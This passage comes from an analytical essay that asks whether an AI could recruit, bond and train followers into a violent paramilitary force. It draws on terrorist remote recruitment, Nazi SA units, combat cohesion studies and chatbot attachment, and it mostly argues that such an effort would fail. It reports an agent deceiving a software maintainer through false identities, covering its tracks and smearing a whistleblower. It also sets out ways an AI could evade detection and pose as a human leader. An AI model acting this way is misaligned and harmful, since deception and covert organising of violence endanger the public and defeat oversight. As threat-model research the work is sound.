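| Online and offline | 39% | 22% |
| Mainly offline | 66% | 58% |

Police or security services stopped every failed plot in the online group. Kenyon and colleagues suggest that people whose extremist activity is online leave traces that make them easier to catch. Attackers in the online group were also more likely than those who radicalised offline to announce their intentions on the internet.

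The 18 per cent figure represents only about three completed plots, because only about 17 of the 108 people in the online group (16 per cent) were attackers. The two groups also attempted different kinds of attack. About two-thirds of the online attackers' plots involved homemade bombs, compared with half of the offline ones, and more than a quarter of the offline plots were unarmed assaults or vandalism, which are much easier to complete. The sample leaves out attackers who died or evaded arrest, some of whom presumably succeeded.

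Professional assessors also rated the online group lowest for identification with an extremist cause and for willingness to commit offences on its behalf. The mixed group scored highest on both. Kenyon and colleagues infer that offline contacts strengthen commitment and make people readier to act. That fits what McAdam found about the Freedom Summer volunteers, though the most committed people could also be the ones who seek out offline contacts.

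The result is mixed for an AI recruiter. Online influence did not make people less committed when they also spent time with extremists in person, so messages might work well as a supplement to that contact. The AI would then need people on the ground to provide it.

### Sabotage for hire

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russian handlers have also used messaging apps to hire people in Europe and Ukraine for arson, vandalism and spying. Many of these recruits have wanted money and, unlike Islamic State's, cared little about the cause.

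A British case shows how such an arrangement can work. In March 2024 a group of men set fire to an east London warehouse that held supplies for Ukraine. Dylan Earl, a young man from the English Midlands, had arranged the attack for the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary force, after contacting it on Telegram. An associate helped him find others to light the fire, so the Russian side depended on men it had not chosen. Its representative complained afterwards that Earl had gone ahead without coordinating properly. Police traced the organisers and several of the other men involved, and in 2025 a court sentenced Earl to 17 years in prison.

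The handler got a warehouse burned at little cost and without sending a Russian officer to London. If the aim is to do damage and deny it, losing the recruits may hardly matter. Ukraine's security service has accused Russian handlers of remotely detonating bombs while recruits were still carrying them. A handler who treats recruits that way can keep finding new ones for a while, but he isn't building a force.

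Hired sabotage may be the easiest of these methods for an AI to copy, because it requires little trust and no shared belief. It might be enough for an AI that wanted one building burned, but in a longer campaign the AI would have to hire new strangers and explain itself to them each time the police arrested the previous group.

### When the other party is a chatbot

So far, AI has appeared only as a hypothetical replacement for a human recruiter. In a few real cases, however, people were talking to an AI.

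On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail, 19, entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. In the preceding weeks he had exchanged thousands of messages with a companion chatbot on the app Replika. When he told it that he was an assassin, it replied admiringly. In 2023 a judge sentenced him to nine years and found that he had formed his intention before the chatbot encouraged him.

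Chail therefore resembles the Garland attacker more than someone whom a recruiter had persuaded, but unlike both, he had no recruiter. A companion chatbot tends to agree with its user, and nothing suggests that this one had a purpose of its own. The case shows that a chatbot can encourage someone already planning violence, but it provides no evidence that one can choose a target and find somebody to attack it.

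A 2026 lawsuit against Google alleges that its chatbot, Gemini, came closer to directing a user. The father of a Florida man who killed himself claims that Gemini drew his son into a delusion and sent him on missions in the physical world. On one mission, according to the complaint, the son went armed to a place near Miami's airport to intercept a truck, which never came. Google has said that Gemini told him it was an AI and repeatedly referred him to a crisis line. The father would naturally have selected messages for the complaint that support his claims.

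If a court accepted that account, it would establish that a chatbot's words had led a person to go somewhere armed, which no persuasion experiment has shown. The case would still involve only one delusional man. Someone in that state might obey an astonishing instruction one day and be unable to follow a simple one the next, so he would be unreliable in a squad.

### An agent with several false names

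In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself) tried to win a stranger's cooperation although nobody had asked it to. AISI, a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, describes the event in its *Incident Report* (2026).

The agents had to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. AISI had given them access to the open internet and switched off filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. It ran the test 122 times with seven models. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, spread across ten of the runs. Seventeen came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

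In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project, where a human maintainer had to approve any change. The agent researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under another name. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), citing Reuters, adds that a 24-year-old student had warned the maintainer about the code, and that the agent then used a second account to try to discredit the student. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

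This is the clearest evidence in this section that an AI might try to manipulate people for its own purposes, or at least as a means to its task. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. But AISI gives several reasons for caution. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its intended limits, though agents sometimes misbehaved even with correct instructions. AISI also could not tell when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or whether it thought the situation was fictional. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by one agent, so they are not 19 independent signs of a tendency.

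The agent was also attempting something much easier than recruitment. It needed one approval from one person, and it hid what the approval was for. A deceived maintainer would not have agreed to serve the AI, and would probably have opposed it after learning the truth. Deception can get a single act from someone who would never knowingly help, but an enforcer has to know that he is using force on people, even if he is mistaken about who gives the orders.

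One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found these and used what it had left. The only help AISI describes the agents getting this way came from other AI agents.

### What distance gives and takes away

Recruiting from a distance makes it easy to reach many people, but Islamic State had few planners who spoke the right language and had the patience to talk to strangers for weeks. An AI could hold all those conversations at once, in any major language, which is an advantage over every recruiter described here. It would also reach more informants and worried relatives, so the advantage depends on how well it could choose whom to approach.

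An AI would not obviously choose recruits better than al-Sudani did. It might notice inconsistencies that a tired human planner would miss. But a competent informant sends the same messages as a sincere recruit, and the AI would have no other information unless it sent someone to check in person, whom it would first have to trust.

Distance also lets recruiters deny involvement. The handlers behind the London fire wanted that deniability, but Islamic State mostly wanted credit, so it asked recruits for videos pledging allegiance that it could use to claim the attack. A recruiter who hides his identity finds it harder to offer people a leader or a cause to be proud of. An AI could pose as an invented human leader, but its hold over the recruits would then depend on nobody finding out.

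Some apparently remote recruiters drew on trust built offline. Australian police said the planner Neil Prakash and members of a cell he advised had links to the same Islamic centre in Melbourne. Another recruiter, who had grown up in Minnesota and moved to Somalia, kept up ties with radicalised Somali Americans around Minneapolis. Not all of these recruiters' success is therefore evidence of what messages between strangers can achieve.

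Recruiters who never meet a recruit can't supervise them well, because they hear only what the recruit chooses to report. Michael Steinbach, then a senior FBI official, described planners as motivating people, offering them a choice of targets and then leaving them to "take care of it". This may be enough for one attack, but an enforcement apparatus needs closer control, because excessive violence can damage it as much as inaction. For example, a beating that turns into a murder may bring in police who had been willing to ignore the beatings.

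### Single acts and small groups

None of these efforts produced a standing force. Most led to one act or attempted act, after which the recruit was dead, in custody or no longer useful. A few came closer to forming a group.

The planner Rachid Kassim contacted several Frenchwomen who had not known one another. When one of them no longer wanted to carry out the attack he had in mind for her, he put her in touch with two women who were preparing a different attack in Paris. Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman treat this as proof of how quickly a planner could adapt, and it does show that a recruiter can introduce strangers by message and get them to plan violence together. But the women's car bomb failed and police arrested them soon afterwards, so they worked together on only one operation.

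Al-Sudani ran a cell in India through Telegram. He coached its members for at least 17 months, which suggests that remote contact can hold people's interest for a long time. The members still had not carried out an attack when the police intervened.

In the Boston area, three men planned to kill the organiser of the Garland event. Only the senior member discussed the plan with Hussain, and he passed Hussain's instructions to an accomplice. Earl played a similar part in London. In both cases the distant recruiter had won over one person, who dealt with the others. Remote recruitment seems most likely to produce a group when it reaches someone who can already gather people around him. But the others may then be loyal to him, and the recruiter can lose the whole group by losing that one man.

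## Comradeship and group life

The small groups in the London and Boston cases each lasted no longer than a single plan, while SA units lasted for years. One SA unit, Sturm 33 in the Berlin district of Charlottenburg, left unusually full records of how its members lived together and came to fight.

Reichardt (2013), in *Violence and Community*, reconstructs the unit's daily life from court files and several hundred newspaper reports from members' trials for murder and serious assault. Reichardt also uses a book some of the men wrote about the unit, and notes on how it worked by Hans Litten, a lawyer who represented their Communist victims. The other sources are 123 private letters that jailed members sent to their comrades and Nazi Party files on 102 of the roughly 300 men.

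Sturm 33 started in spring 1928 in a poor part of Charlottenburg where the Communists already had meeting places, tenants' groups and fighting units. It had about 100 men in 1930 and 300 two years later. The SA split the unit into three in spring 1931, so it isn't clear exactly which men the second figure counts. The men's average age in 1933 was 25, and 87 per cent were too young to have fought at the front in the First World War. Ninety per cent lived in the district.

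In November 1930 about twenty of the unit's men attacked a dance held by a Communist sports club and shot three people. On New Year's Day they stabbed two brothers from a Social Democratic defence association. At the end of January they stabbed a labourer to death, and two days later they shot dead a 23-year-old Communist who had helped organise the dance. The press called the unit the *Mördersturm*, or murder storm, and its men began chanting the name on marches.

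In mid-1927 Franz Pfeffer von Salomon, then head of the SA, ordered that a unit should consist of friends, workmates and sports companions who lived near each other, preferably wanted to work together, and would suit one another in a fight. Some of the SA's comradeship therefore existed before its members joined. Members of Sturm 33 often brought their friends into the unit, and a few brought brothers or cousins.

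### Evenings in the tavern

Each Sturm had a regular tavern where the men met every day. Sturm 33 used one called Zur Altstadt from September 1930 until the Berlin police president closed it in January 1932. A swastika flag hung from the ceiling, a guard stood at the door, and the windows had shutters that bolted from the inside. The men treated almost any stranger who came in as an enemy. Berlin had 20 of these taverns in 1928 and apparently 107 in 1931.

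New members swore an oath to the group and got a nickname. The names included Booze Hound, Beer Glass King and Revolver Snout, and most referred to a man's looks, drinking, sex or violence. Nicknames helped hide members' identities from witnesses during attacks, but they also marked who belonged. One man who had been in prison for fifteen months received a card from the tavern and wrote back that he didn't know who several of the signers were, because they had new nicknames.

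The men drank heavily, often before attacks. The landlord later claimed compensation for 152.5 half barrels of beer for the first three months of 1931 alone. Brutality earned a man respect among the others. One member said in the tavern that stabbing a Communist to death was worth two years in prison, and an 18-year-old boasted there about the attack on the two brothers. A Communist magazine claimed that the same youth stuck plasters on his chest to fake wounds from fights that had never happened. The magazine was not neutral, but if the story is true, he thought his friends would admire him for being hurt.

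The unit's leaders, who had long experience in other paramilitary groups, were among its most violent men. A new recruit could see that their violence had earned them respect.

Membership also weakened a man's other relationships. Many of the men were unemployed and already on bad terms with their parents. The Sturm gave them company, but service and prison sentences made it harder to find or keep a job. Reichardt describes the unit as something that both made up for their isolation and deepened it. A jailed 21-year-old asked a comrade to visit more often and to stop always sending his mother along, because she cried and spoiled his mood. Another man wrote that for a long time he had found the men of a Sturm in Pankow less likeable than "our 33ers", although both groups belonged to the same organisation.

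### Violence and belief

Nazi propaganda promised a national community whose members would make sacrifices for one another. In Reichardt's account, this was only a slogan to an unemployed young man until he had been in a fight. He and his comrades protected one another, shared the guilt for whatever they had done, and celebrated together afterwards. He could then believe in the national community because he had, in a sense, already lived in a small one. On this view, a recruit doesn't need to be a convinced Nazi before he first hits somebody, because fighting alongside his comrades does much to convince him.

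The violence also attracted more men. Newspapers covered the murder trials in hundreds of articles between April and September 1931, and that October a member wrote to his leader about how popular the unit had become.

*Die SA in der nationalsozialistischen »Machtergreifung« in Berlin und Brandenburg 1926–1934* (Schuster 2005) gives more weight to what the men thought before they joined. Schuster accepts that hardship may have radicalised many of them, but argues that the direction they took depended on prejudices they already had. He also objects to older histories that present ordinary stormtroopers as ignorant tools of Hitler and Röhm. Membership of the SA was voluntary until 1933 and demanded a great deal, so he treats the men as people who knew what they were supporting.

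Both accounts could be partly right. A man might arrive hating Communists and only later become willing to stab one. But the records of Sturm 33 can't show how much the unit changed its members, because a unit famous for murder would also have attracted men who liked violence. To measure the unit's own effect, a historian would need to know how violent the men were before they joined, or compare them with similar men who joined a less violent Sturm.

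There are other reasons not to generalise too far from Sturm 33. It is well documented because it was notorious, while most of the hundred other Berlin units that met in taverns never became known for murder. Members who left after a month wrote no prison letters, and the prisoners who did write had good reason to stay on friendly terms with the people sending them food parcels. Schuster stresses that the SA's membership and methods varied greatly by region. Even within Berlin, Sturm 33 had proportionally far fewer workers than the SA as a whole, according to one police count that Reichardt doesn't entirely trust.

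### Why soldiers stay

Studies of armies examine the related problem of why men stay with a group when leaving would be safer, and they cover many more people than one Berlin tavern did.

In their classic study, *Cohesion and Disintegration in the Wehrmacht in World War II* (1948), Edward Shils and Morris Janowitz used captured documents and interrogations of German prisoners to examine why most German units fought on when they were clearly losing. They concluded that a soldier usually kept going as long as his squad or platoon gave him companionship and a leader he could identify with. Political belief mattered much less to most men, though a minority of committed Nazis helped hold the units together.

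*Cowards and Heroes* (2003), by Dora Costa and Matthew Kahn, draws on better data on desertion, the service records of Union soldiers in the American Civil War. It found that men were less likely to desert from companies whose members resembled each other in ethnicity, occupation and age. The make-up of the company predicted loyalty better than ideology or morale did. But similarity is only an indirect measure of friendship, and Costa and Kahn had to infer a man's ideology from clues such as how his home county had voted. Measuring belief so crudely tends to understate its effect.

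The historian Omer Bartov disputes the German case. In *Hitler's Army* (1991) he points out that heavy losses on the Eastern Front kept destroying small groups of comrades, yet the army went on fighting. He attributes this to Nazi indoctrination and savage discipline, under which the army executed as many as 15,000 of its own soldiers. Robert MacCoun, Elizabeth Kier and Aaron Belkin raise another objection in *Does Social Cohesion Determine Motivation in Combat?* (2006). They distinguish liking one's comrades from sharing a commitment to the task, and find that the shared commitment better predicts how well a group performs.

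Sturm 33 didn't execute deserters, and a member who had had enough could stay at home. Coercion therefore explains less about why men stayed in the SA than about why soldiers stayed in the German army, and friendship and belief explain more. None of this research tests Reichardt's stronger claim that violence itself produces belief, but it makes it plausible that a man with weak political convictions would keep turning up for the sake of his comrades. An organiser can't count on that loyalty, though, because a close group can also decide to leave together.

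### Attachment to a chatbot

An AI building a Sturm would have to deal with both its followers' attachment to it and their attachment to one another. Chatbots are already good at getting people attached to them. A chatbot can talk to a man every night, praise him, give him a nickname and remember what he has told it. It can't fight beside him or share the guilt afterwards, and it would know he had stayed at home only if he or somebody else told it.

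The best evidence on attachment comes from protests over GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that many people used as a confidant. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, users campaigned under the hashtag #keep4o, and the company restored GPT-4o within days. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts, posted over nine days by 381 accounts. About 27 per cent of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and about 13 per cent described relying on it for work or other practical purposes.

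In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) followed the campaign for longer and collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 per cent cited trust or an ongoing relationship. Of the posts clear enough to classify, 11 per cent were mainly about collective action, such as circulating petitions or keeping the campaign visible. These shares are approximate because a language model sorted the posts and nearly a quarter of them fitted none of Wu's themes.

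*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets the protests as grief at the loss of a companion, and cites a researcher's warning that such attachment can lead users to oppose a model's retirement. Grief explains only part of the protests, because many posts in both collections complained about lost work or about a company taking away something users had paid for. Lai found that the removal of choice helped turn private complaints into a shared protest. People who had each been talking to GPT-4o alone found one another once they shared a grievance.

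Neither study provides evidence that GPT-4o organised the campaign. The protesters wrote posts and signed petitions, which took little effort, and OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026 anyway. They were much more like the protective public in *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* than like stormtroopers. They were also scattered, since their posts were in 38 languages.

### Spiral personas

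GPT-4o may have played a more active part in another set of online communities. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) looked through hundreds and possibly thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit, and found users who believed they had "awakened" a persona within a chatbot. Lopez calls these "spiral personas" because many were preoccupied with spirals, consciousness and a vague mystical doctrine. Most of the cases began with GPT-4o, and the number grew sharply from April 2025.

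A user and a persona called themselves a "dyad" and started a project, often one the user would not otherwise have taken on. Some spread prompts designed to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots. Others wrote manifestos, campaigned for AI rights, or set up forums and chat servers. Moderators of ordinary forums often removed the dyads' posts, which gave the dyads another reason to set up their own spaces.

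These people founded groups at least partly because of what a chatbot had told them, but the groups were poorly suited to making friends. The AI wrote most of what users posted, and some users stopped writing anything themselves. Two people could spend hours copying messages between their chatbots and learn almost nothing about each other. In one exchange, the personas switched to encoded text that their users probably couldn't read. Lopez decoded it and found a commitment to non-violence. Some users were upset to discover that other people had reached the same supposedly personal insights with their own chatbots. Lopez describes no regular in-person meetings.

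Lopez collected her cases by hand and gives no counts, so it is unclear from her account how many people were involved or harmed. One commenter disputes the word "parasitic". He argues that if users sincerely think a persona is a suffering being, posting strange texts on its behalf is misguided altruism, which nobody could understand without asking what the users believe. Lopez replies that a parasite's host may also feel happy and generous, and that much of the users' motivation comes from an inflated sense of importance that the AI encourages.

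An AI might recruit people in either way, but belief in a persona seems to have been fragile. Lopez reports that people usually recovered when the chatbot told a lie too obvious to ignore, and the phenomenon subsided after OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025. Unlike a user whose only bond was with the persona, a stormtrooper who began to doubt the party still had friends in the tavern who could persuade him to stay, and he would lose them if he left.

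### Four agents invite people to a park

AI agents have also tried to bring people together physically. In 2025 the AI Village project gave four agents their own computers, internet access and a shared chat, and let them choose a goal. They decided to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. *Season 2 Recap*, published by AI Digest, which runs the project, describes what happened.

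The agents sent eight emails to venues in 26 days. One venue cost $7,500, which the agents didn't have, because the OpenAI model o3 had invented the event's budget. After nearly three weeks the human organisers told them to give up on venues and choose a park. o3 then invented a mailing list of 93 people, and all four agents spent four days looking for it, even after several humans had told them it did not exist. On 18 June, 23 people came to Dolores Park in San Francisco to hear the story.

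These models are far behind those of 2026, so their mistakes are a poorer guide to what an agent could organise today than who came and why. One of the agents had asked on Twitter for a human to run the event, and Larissa Schiavo volunteered. Schiavo writes in *PRIMARY HOPE* that the attendees were mostly people she knew, including her fiancé and one of her bosses, along with others interested in AI safety. One attendee said they had flown in from Texas. Schiavo thinks most of them came out of curiosity, as she did. The human organisers also supplied a person to film the event.

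The agents got a group of people to gather. A good part of the crowd seems to have come through Schiavo's friendships, as Nazi recruits came through clubs and workplaces. Nobody had to take a risk or come back the following week, although there was a second picnic.

A later attempt went similarly. The agents arranged park clean-ups and got 13 sign-ups, according to *Adopt a park and get it cleaned!*, a page on the project's website. The page's summary is machine-written and carries a warning that it may contain errors. One outsider became the agents' main ally and organised her own group. The first documented clean-up was one she did spontaneously in Philadelphia.

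### A hundred recruits on a map

Schiavo and her friends already lived near one another. Followers an AI won over one at a time would mostly live far apart, and the earlier hypothetical estimate of 100 recruits did not account for this.

Suppose that a country of 60 million consists of 120 cities of half a million people each, and that the recruits are distributed among them at random. A squad needs at least ten people in the same city. By a standard probability calculation, the results look like this:

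| Recruits in the country | Average per city | Cities with at least ten |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.8 | Almost certainly none |
| 500 | 4.2 | About 1 |
| 1,000 | 8.3 | About 39 |
| 5,000 | 41.7 | All 120 |

In the earlier estimate, doubling any factor doubled the number of recruits. But doubling the number of recruits from 500 to 1,000 raises the number of usable groups from about one to 39. Below 500, nearly every recruit is in a city without enough others to form one.

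Ten people in a city of half a million could still live an hour from one another, which is too far for most of them to meet every evening. Berlin had a little over four million residents in 1931, so the SA had a tavern for roughly every 40,000 of them. At that ratio, a country of 60 million would need 1,500 meeting places. Even with ten people at each, the AI would need 15,000 recruits. The earlier estimate was 100 recruits for every million people reached, so the AI would have to reach 150 million people, more than twice the country's population. At the most optimistic rate in that estimate, 5,000 per million, it would have to reach only 3 million, but that rate came from people who already belonged to an organisation.

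Real followers would be more clustered than the random scattering the table assumes, because people with similar views often live near each other and recruits bring in their friends. Some followers could also travel, as the Italian squads did when they went from village to village by lorry, but the men in those squads generally knew each other already.

An AI could also concentrate on one city. If it reached all half a million residents, the earlier rates would give it 50 recruits, enough for several squads. But about 5,000 people would have heard the dangerous request, and if one per cent of them told the police, the same force would receive 50 reports. Those would be much harder to miss than 50 reports spread across 50 cities, which might look unrelated, so gathering recruits in one place would make the AI easier to detect.

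### Introducing followers to each other

An AI with enough followers in one place could put them in touch with each other. It might do this better than the SA, because it would know from thousands of conversations where people lived, what they enjoyed and whom they might get on with. Pfeffer von Salomon had to rely on local leaders to find out who was friends with whom. *Cowards and Heroes* suggests that companies of similar people would be the most loyal, and an AI could plausibly judge similarity from text.

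Introductions between strangers can work, as they did among the women Rachid Kassim contacted in France. But friends who join a unit together have known each other for years and can vouch for one another. People introduced by an AI have only its assessment of each other to rely on, and that assessment is based only on what they have typed. Abu Sa'ad al-Sudani had the same problem when he unknowingly introduced a recruit to an FBI informant.

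Groups make an informant more valuable, because an informant who joins one can identify everybody he meets, while one who talks only to the AI can't identify any other follower. If two in every hundred people who accept an introduction work for the police, a group of ten has about an 18 per cent chance of containing at least one of them, and a group of 50 about a 64 per cent chance. Sturm 33 had less to fear from informants, because it met under a flag in a tavern that the whole neighbourhood knew about.

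Followers who meet can also compare what the AI has told them. It may have posed as a human leader to one and as an awakened machine to another, or promised both of them the same position. Such contradictions stay hidden while followers talk only to the AI, but one evening together could expose them. An AI that told everyone the same story would avoid this problem, but it could no longer tailor its appeal to each listener.

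The AI might do better to recruit people who are already friends, as the 1927 order recommended. They would need no introductions, would live near one another, and would probably have somewhere to meet. They would also have trusted each other long before they trusted the AI, and could discuss its instructions when it wasn't there.

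## Where the skill in violence came from

Old friends may trust each other completely without knowing how to carry out a raid. The squads and the SA had many members like that, but they also had members with earlier training from an army or another paramilitary group. An AI that won over a circle of friends would still need to find that experience.

### Soldiers, lorries and local guides

According to Saluppo, war veterans in Italy planned and coordinated the raids together with soldiers still on active duty. The squad leaders he describes had been wartime officers in the Arditi, Alpini or Bersaglieri (assault troops, mountain troops and light infantry), and the younger men looked up to them. When a court tried the squad that had kidnapped the town clerk of Adria, most of its members were between 14 and 16. The secretary of the local Fascist branch had guided them.

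Almost all the squads had lorries, which extended their range to hundreds of miles. Their leaders could gather men from a wide area and send them against a single village, where they would far outnumber anyone who resisted. Saluppo points out that a failed raid might have led the Socialists to organise an armed defence, and would have damaged the squads' morale. Their numbers made failure unlikely, so a novice could probably go on several raids before he faced a serious fight.

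Victims were less likely to recognise men from another town or province, but these men didn't know the area, so landowners or farmers showed them the way and identified the people they had come for. Most of the men who came by lorry needed no special skill, because an ex-officer had planned the attack and a local man knew the victim's house.

### From the Freikorps to Sturm 33

After the war, Germany's new republic relied on volunteer units called the Freikorps to put down revolutionary uprisings, including those in Berlin and Munich. Other units fought in the Baltic. The Nazis later honoured this service highly. Portal Militärgeschichte's *Communist and Socialist Claims to the Frontkämpfer Legacy, 1918-1919* describes a commentary on their civil service law that gave such men the same status as veterans of Verdun.

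The Freikorps were much smaller than the wartime German army. *Loose Cannons* (Koenig, 2023) puts their membership at 400,000 at most, compared with 11.2 million German veterans of the war. Many Freikorps members had never served in the war.

The first stormtroopers were about the right age to have served in one or the other. Mook (2010), in *The First Nazis, 1919*, analyses an SA roster of 239 names from October 1921. The average birth year was 1899, so a typical member would have turned 18 in 1917. Birth dates don't show who fought, but many of these men could have seen the last year or two of the war. The men of Sturm 33 were about nine years younger, so a typical member was around ten when the war ended.

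The two men who led Sturm 33, whose careers Reichardt traces, were hardly older. Friedrich Eugen Hahn, an army major's son, joined a nationalist youth league in 1919, when he was 13. He then joined a large antisemitic league and later the Black Reichswehr, a secret, illegal reserve of the German army that drew many of its men from disbanded Freikorps. After two more nationalist associations, he joined the SA in 1926. He took over Sturm 33 two years later, at 21, while working in a bank.

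When Hahn fled to Holland in 1931 to escape a criminal charge, Hans Maikowski succeeded him at 23. Maikowski had received paramilitary training at 16 from a group called Olympia. In 1924 he joined a regular infantry regiment as a temporary volunteer, but the army already had more officers than posts for them, so he left the next year for the Frontbann, which stood in for the banned SA.

Reichardt names no Freikorps in either man's career. Whatever they learned from the war generation reached them through the groups that came afterwards.

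This helps explain how Sturm 33 could become so dangerous when 87 per cent of its men had been too young for the front, compared with 89.4 per cent of the Berlin SA as a whole. Paramilitary groups kept training boys throughout the 1920s, and one experienced leader could teach what he knew to a hundred men who had no other training. If the 87 per cent figure holds for all 300 members of Sturm 33, about 39 of them were also old enough to have fought.

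However, Reichardt has more evidence of the leaders' prestige than of any lessons they gave. He mentions training exercises among the activities that attracted young men to the SA, but the unit's best-known attacks, such as the New Year's Day attack by around twenty men on two brothers, didn't take much military skill. Hahn and Maikowski may have mattered less as instructors than as leaders who could hold a unit together and were willing to go first into a fight.

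In *‘Milksops’ and ‘Bemedalled Old Men’*, Kristian Mennen questions the older view that radicalised veterans passed through the Freikorps and became the backbone of Nazism. The largest veterans' organisations were not politically active. The two most distinctive, the Reichsbanner and the right-wing Stahlhelm, defined front experience in a way that implicitly excluded the generation that had grown up during the war. Mennen doesn't hold either of them mainly responsible for making German politics more brutal. The SA accepted boys who had missed the war and offered them something that at least looked like soldiering.

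### How the veterans voted

If the war had made millions of men violent, recruiters would have had an enormous supply. The best quantitative evidence on this concerns votes. Almost none of the German army's wartime rosters survive, so Koenig used census data to estimate how many former soldiers lived in each of 362 constituencies. He then tracked how those constituencies voted in 14 elections between 1893 and 1933. If constituencies with more veterans moved further to the right after the war than those with fewer, and nothing else about them explains the difference, the veterans probably caused it.

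For every additional percentage point of veterans in the population, the right-wing vote rose by about 1.2 points compared with elections before the war. Koenig takes the size of the effect as a sign that veterans also influenced people who had not fought. Men in some war-related occupations were more likely to be exempt from service, so the number of veterans in a place depended partly on factors unrelated to its politics. When Koenig used this variation as a check, he found an even larger effect. In a calculation he calls speculative, the right would have received 17 points less on average without the veterans' influence, perhaps enough to allow a democratic coalition in 1932 or 1933.

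The shift had already happened by January 1919, two months after the armistice, and it lasted until the republic ended. Koenig found that exposure to violence could not explain it. He thinks the most likely reason is that veterans accepted the myth that the left had betrayed an undefeated army, though he calls his evidence for this suggestive. The conservative German National People's Party benefited most. In the 1930s, the veterans' effect on the Nazi vote disappeared.

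So the veterans helped to bring down German democracy, but mostly by voting, which takes no military skill. Even if every member of the Freikorps had been a veteran, the Freikorps would have included less than 4 per cent of the men who came home. But the careers of Hahn and Maikowski suggest that a small minority was enough to train others. For a recruiter, this means that even when millions of trained men share a grievance, nearly all of them may stay out of a private army.

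### Why hurting people is hard

The sociologist Randall Collins gives a reason experienced people might matter even when an attack requires little technique. In *Violence* (2008), he uses photographs, video recordings and eyewitness accounts to argue that most people find it very difficult to hurt someone face to face because confrontation makes them tense and afraid. Most quarrels therefore end in threats and insults, and people who do come to blows usually fight badly. Anger or ideology can bring someone to a confrontation, but Collins doesn't think either is enough to overcome that tension and fear.

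In Collins's account, certain situations help people get past this tension. Several attackers may face one person who is isolated or already frightened. An audience may expect a fight and encourage it. Distance also helps, because someone who can't see the victim's face feels less tension. Sometimes a group that has been tense for a long time finds its opponent suddenly helpless and keeps beating him long after it serves any purpose, which Collins calls "forward panic". He thinks a small minority does most of the violence even in favourable situations.

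Much of this fits the squads and the SA. Both usually sent large groups to attack a few people. A correspondent for the Socialist newspaper *Avanti!* reported from Ferrara that some squad members were not bad people individually but became unrecognisable when they gathered for a raid. Saluppo describes men who kept punching and kicking a victim already on the ground. He also thinks that describing raids as military operations weakened the squads' inhibitions, especially among young men who had never been in a war.

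Critics of Collins mainly object that he explains how a fight unfolds but neglects why some people go looking for one. They also doubt that reluctance to fight shows a special difficulty with confrontation. People may hold back because they could be injured or imprisoned, or because they think violence is wrong. Collins also draws on a weak source, the American military writer S. L. A. Marshall, who claimed that no more than about a quarter of infantrymen fired their weapons in combat during the Second World War. Historians have since found no sign that Marshall collected the figures systematically, though Collins has other evidence.

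The Italian evidence partly supports the critics. Witnesses remembered squad members laughing during attacks, and Saluppo found that they were often more brutal towards people they knew. Collins could reply that the attackers already had complete control, so no tension remained to stop them. That may be true, but the theory becomes hard to test if hesitation counts as evidence of tension and cruelty counts as evidence that the situation removed it.

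An AI would have trouble getting its followers to fight under either view. If Collins is right, they need other people around them when the violence starts, preferably including someone who has fought before. The AI could talk to a man through an earpiece, but he might find it easy to ignore because it shares none of the danger. If the critics are right, the AI has to find people who already want to fight or give others a strong enough reason to, and the persuasion experiments haven't shown that it can do either.

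### Good instructions and unskilled hands

Part of what the veterans contributed in Italy was knowledge. They decided who should be where and when, which an AI could probably do well. It could also answer questions at any hour and compare what had happened in many places. The squads' local guides provided information too, which an AI might get from records or from its followers. But people would still have to drive the lorry and practise for themselves.

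No one has run an experiment on how far AI advice improves skill in violence. Laboratory work is a distant analogy, since it also depends on things people learn by doing. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly gave 77 of them access to leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet only. Everyone could spend four hours a day in a laboratory for eight weeks, working on five tasks without human guidance.

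The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four people with AI help (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) succeeded. Experts and skilled forecasters had expected about 27 per cent to succeed with AI and 12 per cent without.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. By Hong and colleagues' calculation, it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. There were signs of a smaller effect. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. When they pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range, 0.7 to 2.6, included no benefit.

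Perhaps more relevant here, both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model. Between the second week and the eighth, participants with access to AI came to think less of its help, while those without access increasingly believed that it would have helped them. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not notice when an answer is wrong or know what to ask next, and that some manual skills are easier to learn from a demonstration than from text.

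All the models in the trial dated from mid-2025, and current ones are much more capable. An AI that could watch through a camera and correct mistakes as they happened might also do better. The trial tested laboratory work, not violence. Its participants had a fully equipped laboratory and unlimited attempts, whereas a squad that bungles a raid may not get another chance. But a raid by thirty men on one house requires less precision than assembling DNA. If violence is difficult mainly because it takes nerve, as Collins believes, better instructions might not help much even if people could follow them perfectly.

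### People who are already trained

The obvious way around these problems is to recruit people with experience, so an AI might look for former soldiers, police officers or members of an existing armed group. The fighters Islamic State had trained abroad did better than the amateurs its planners coached by message, which supports this approach.

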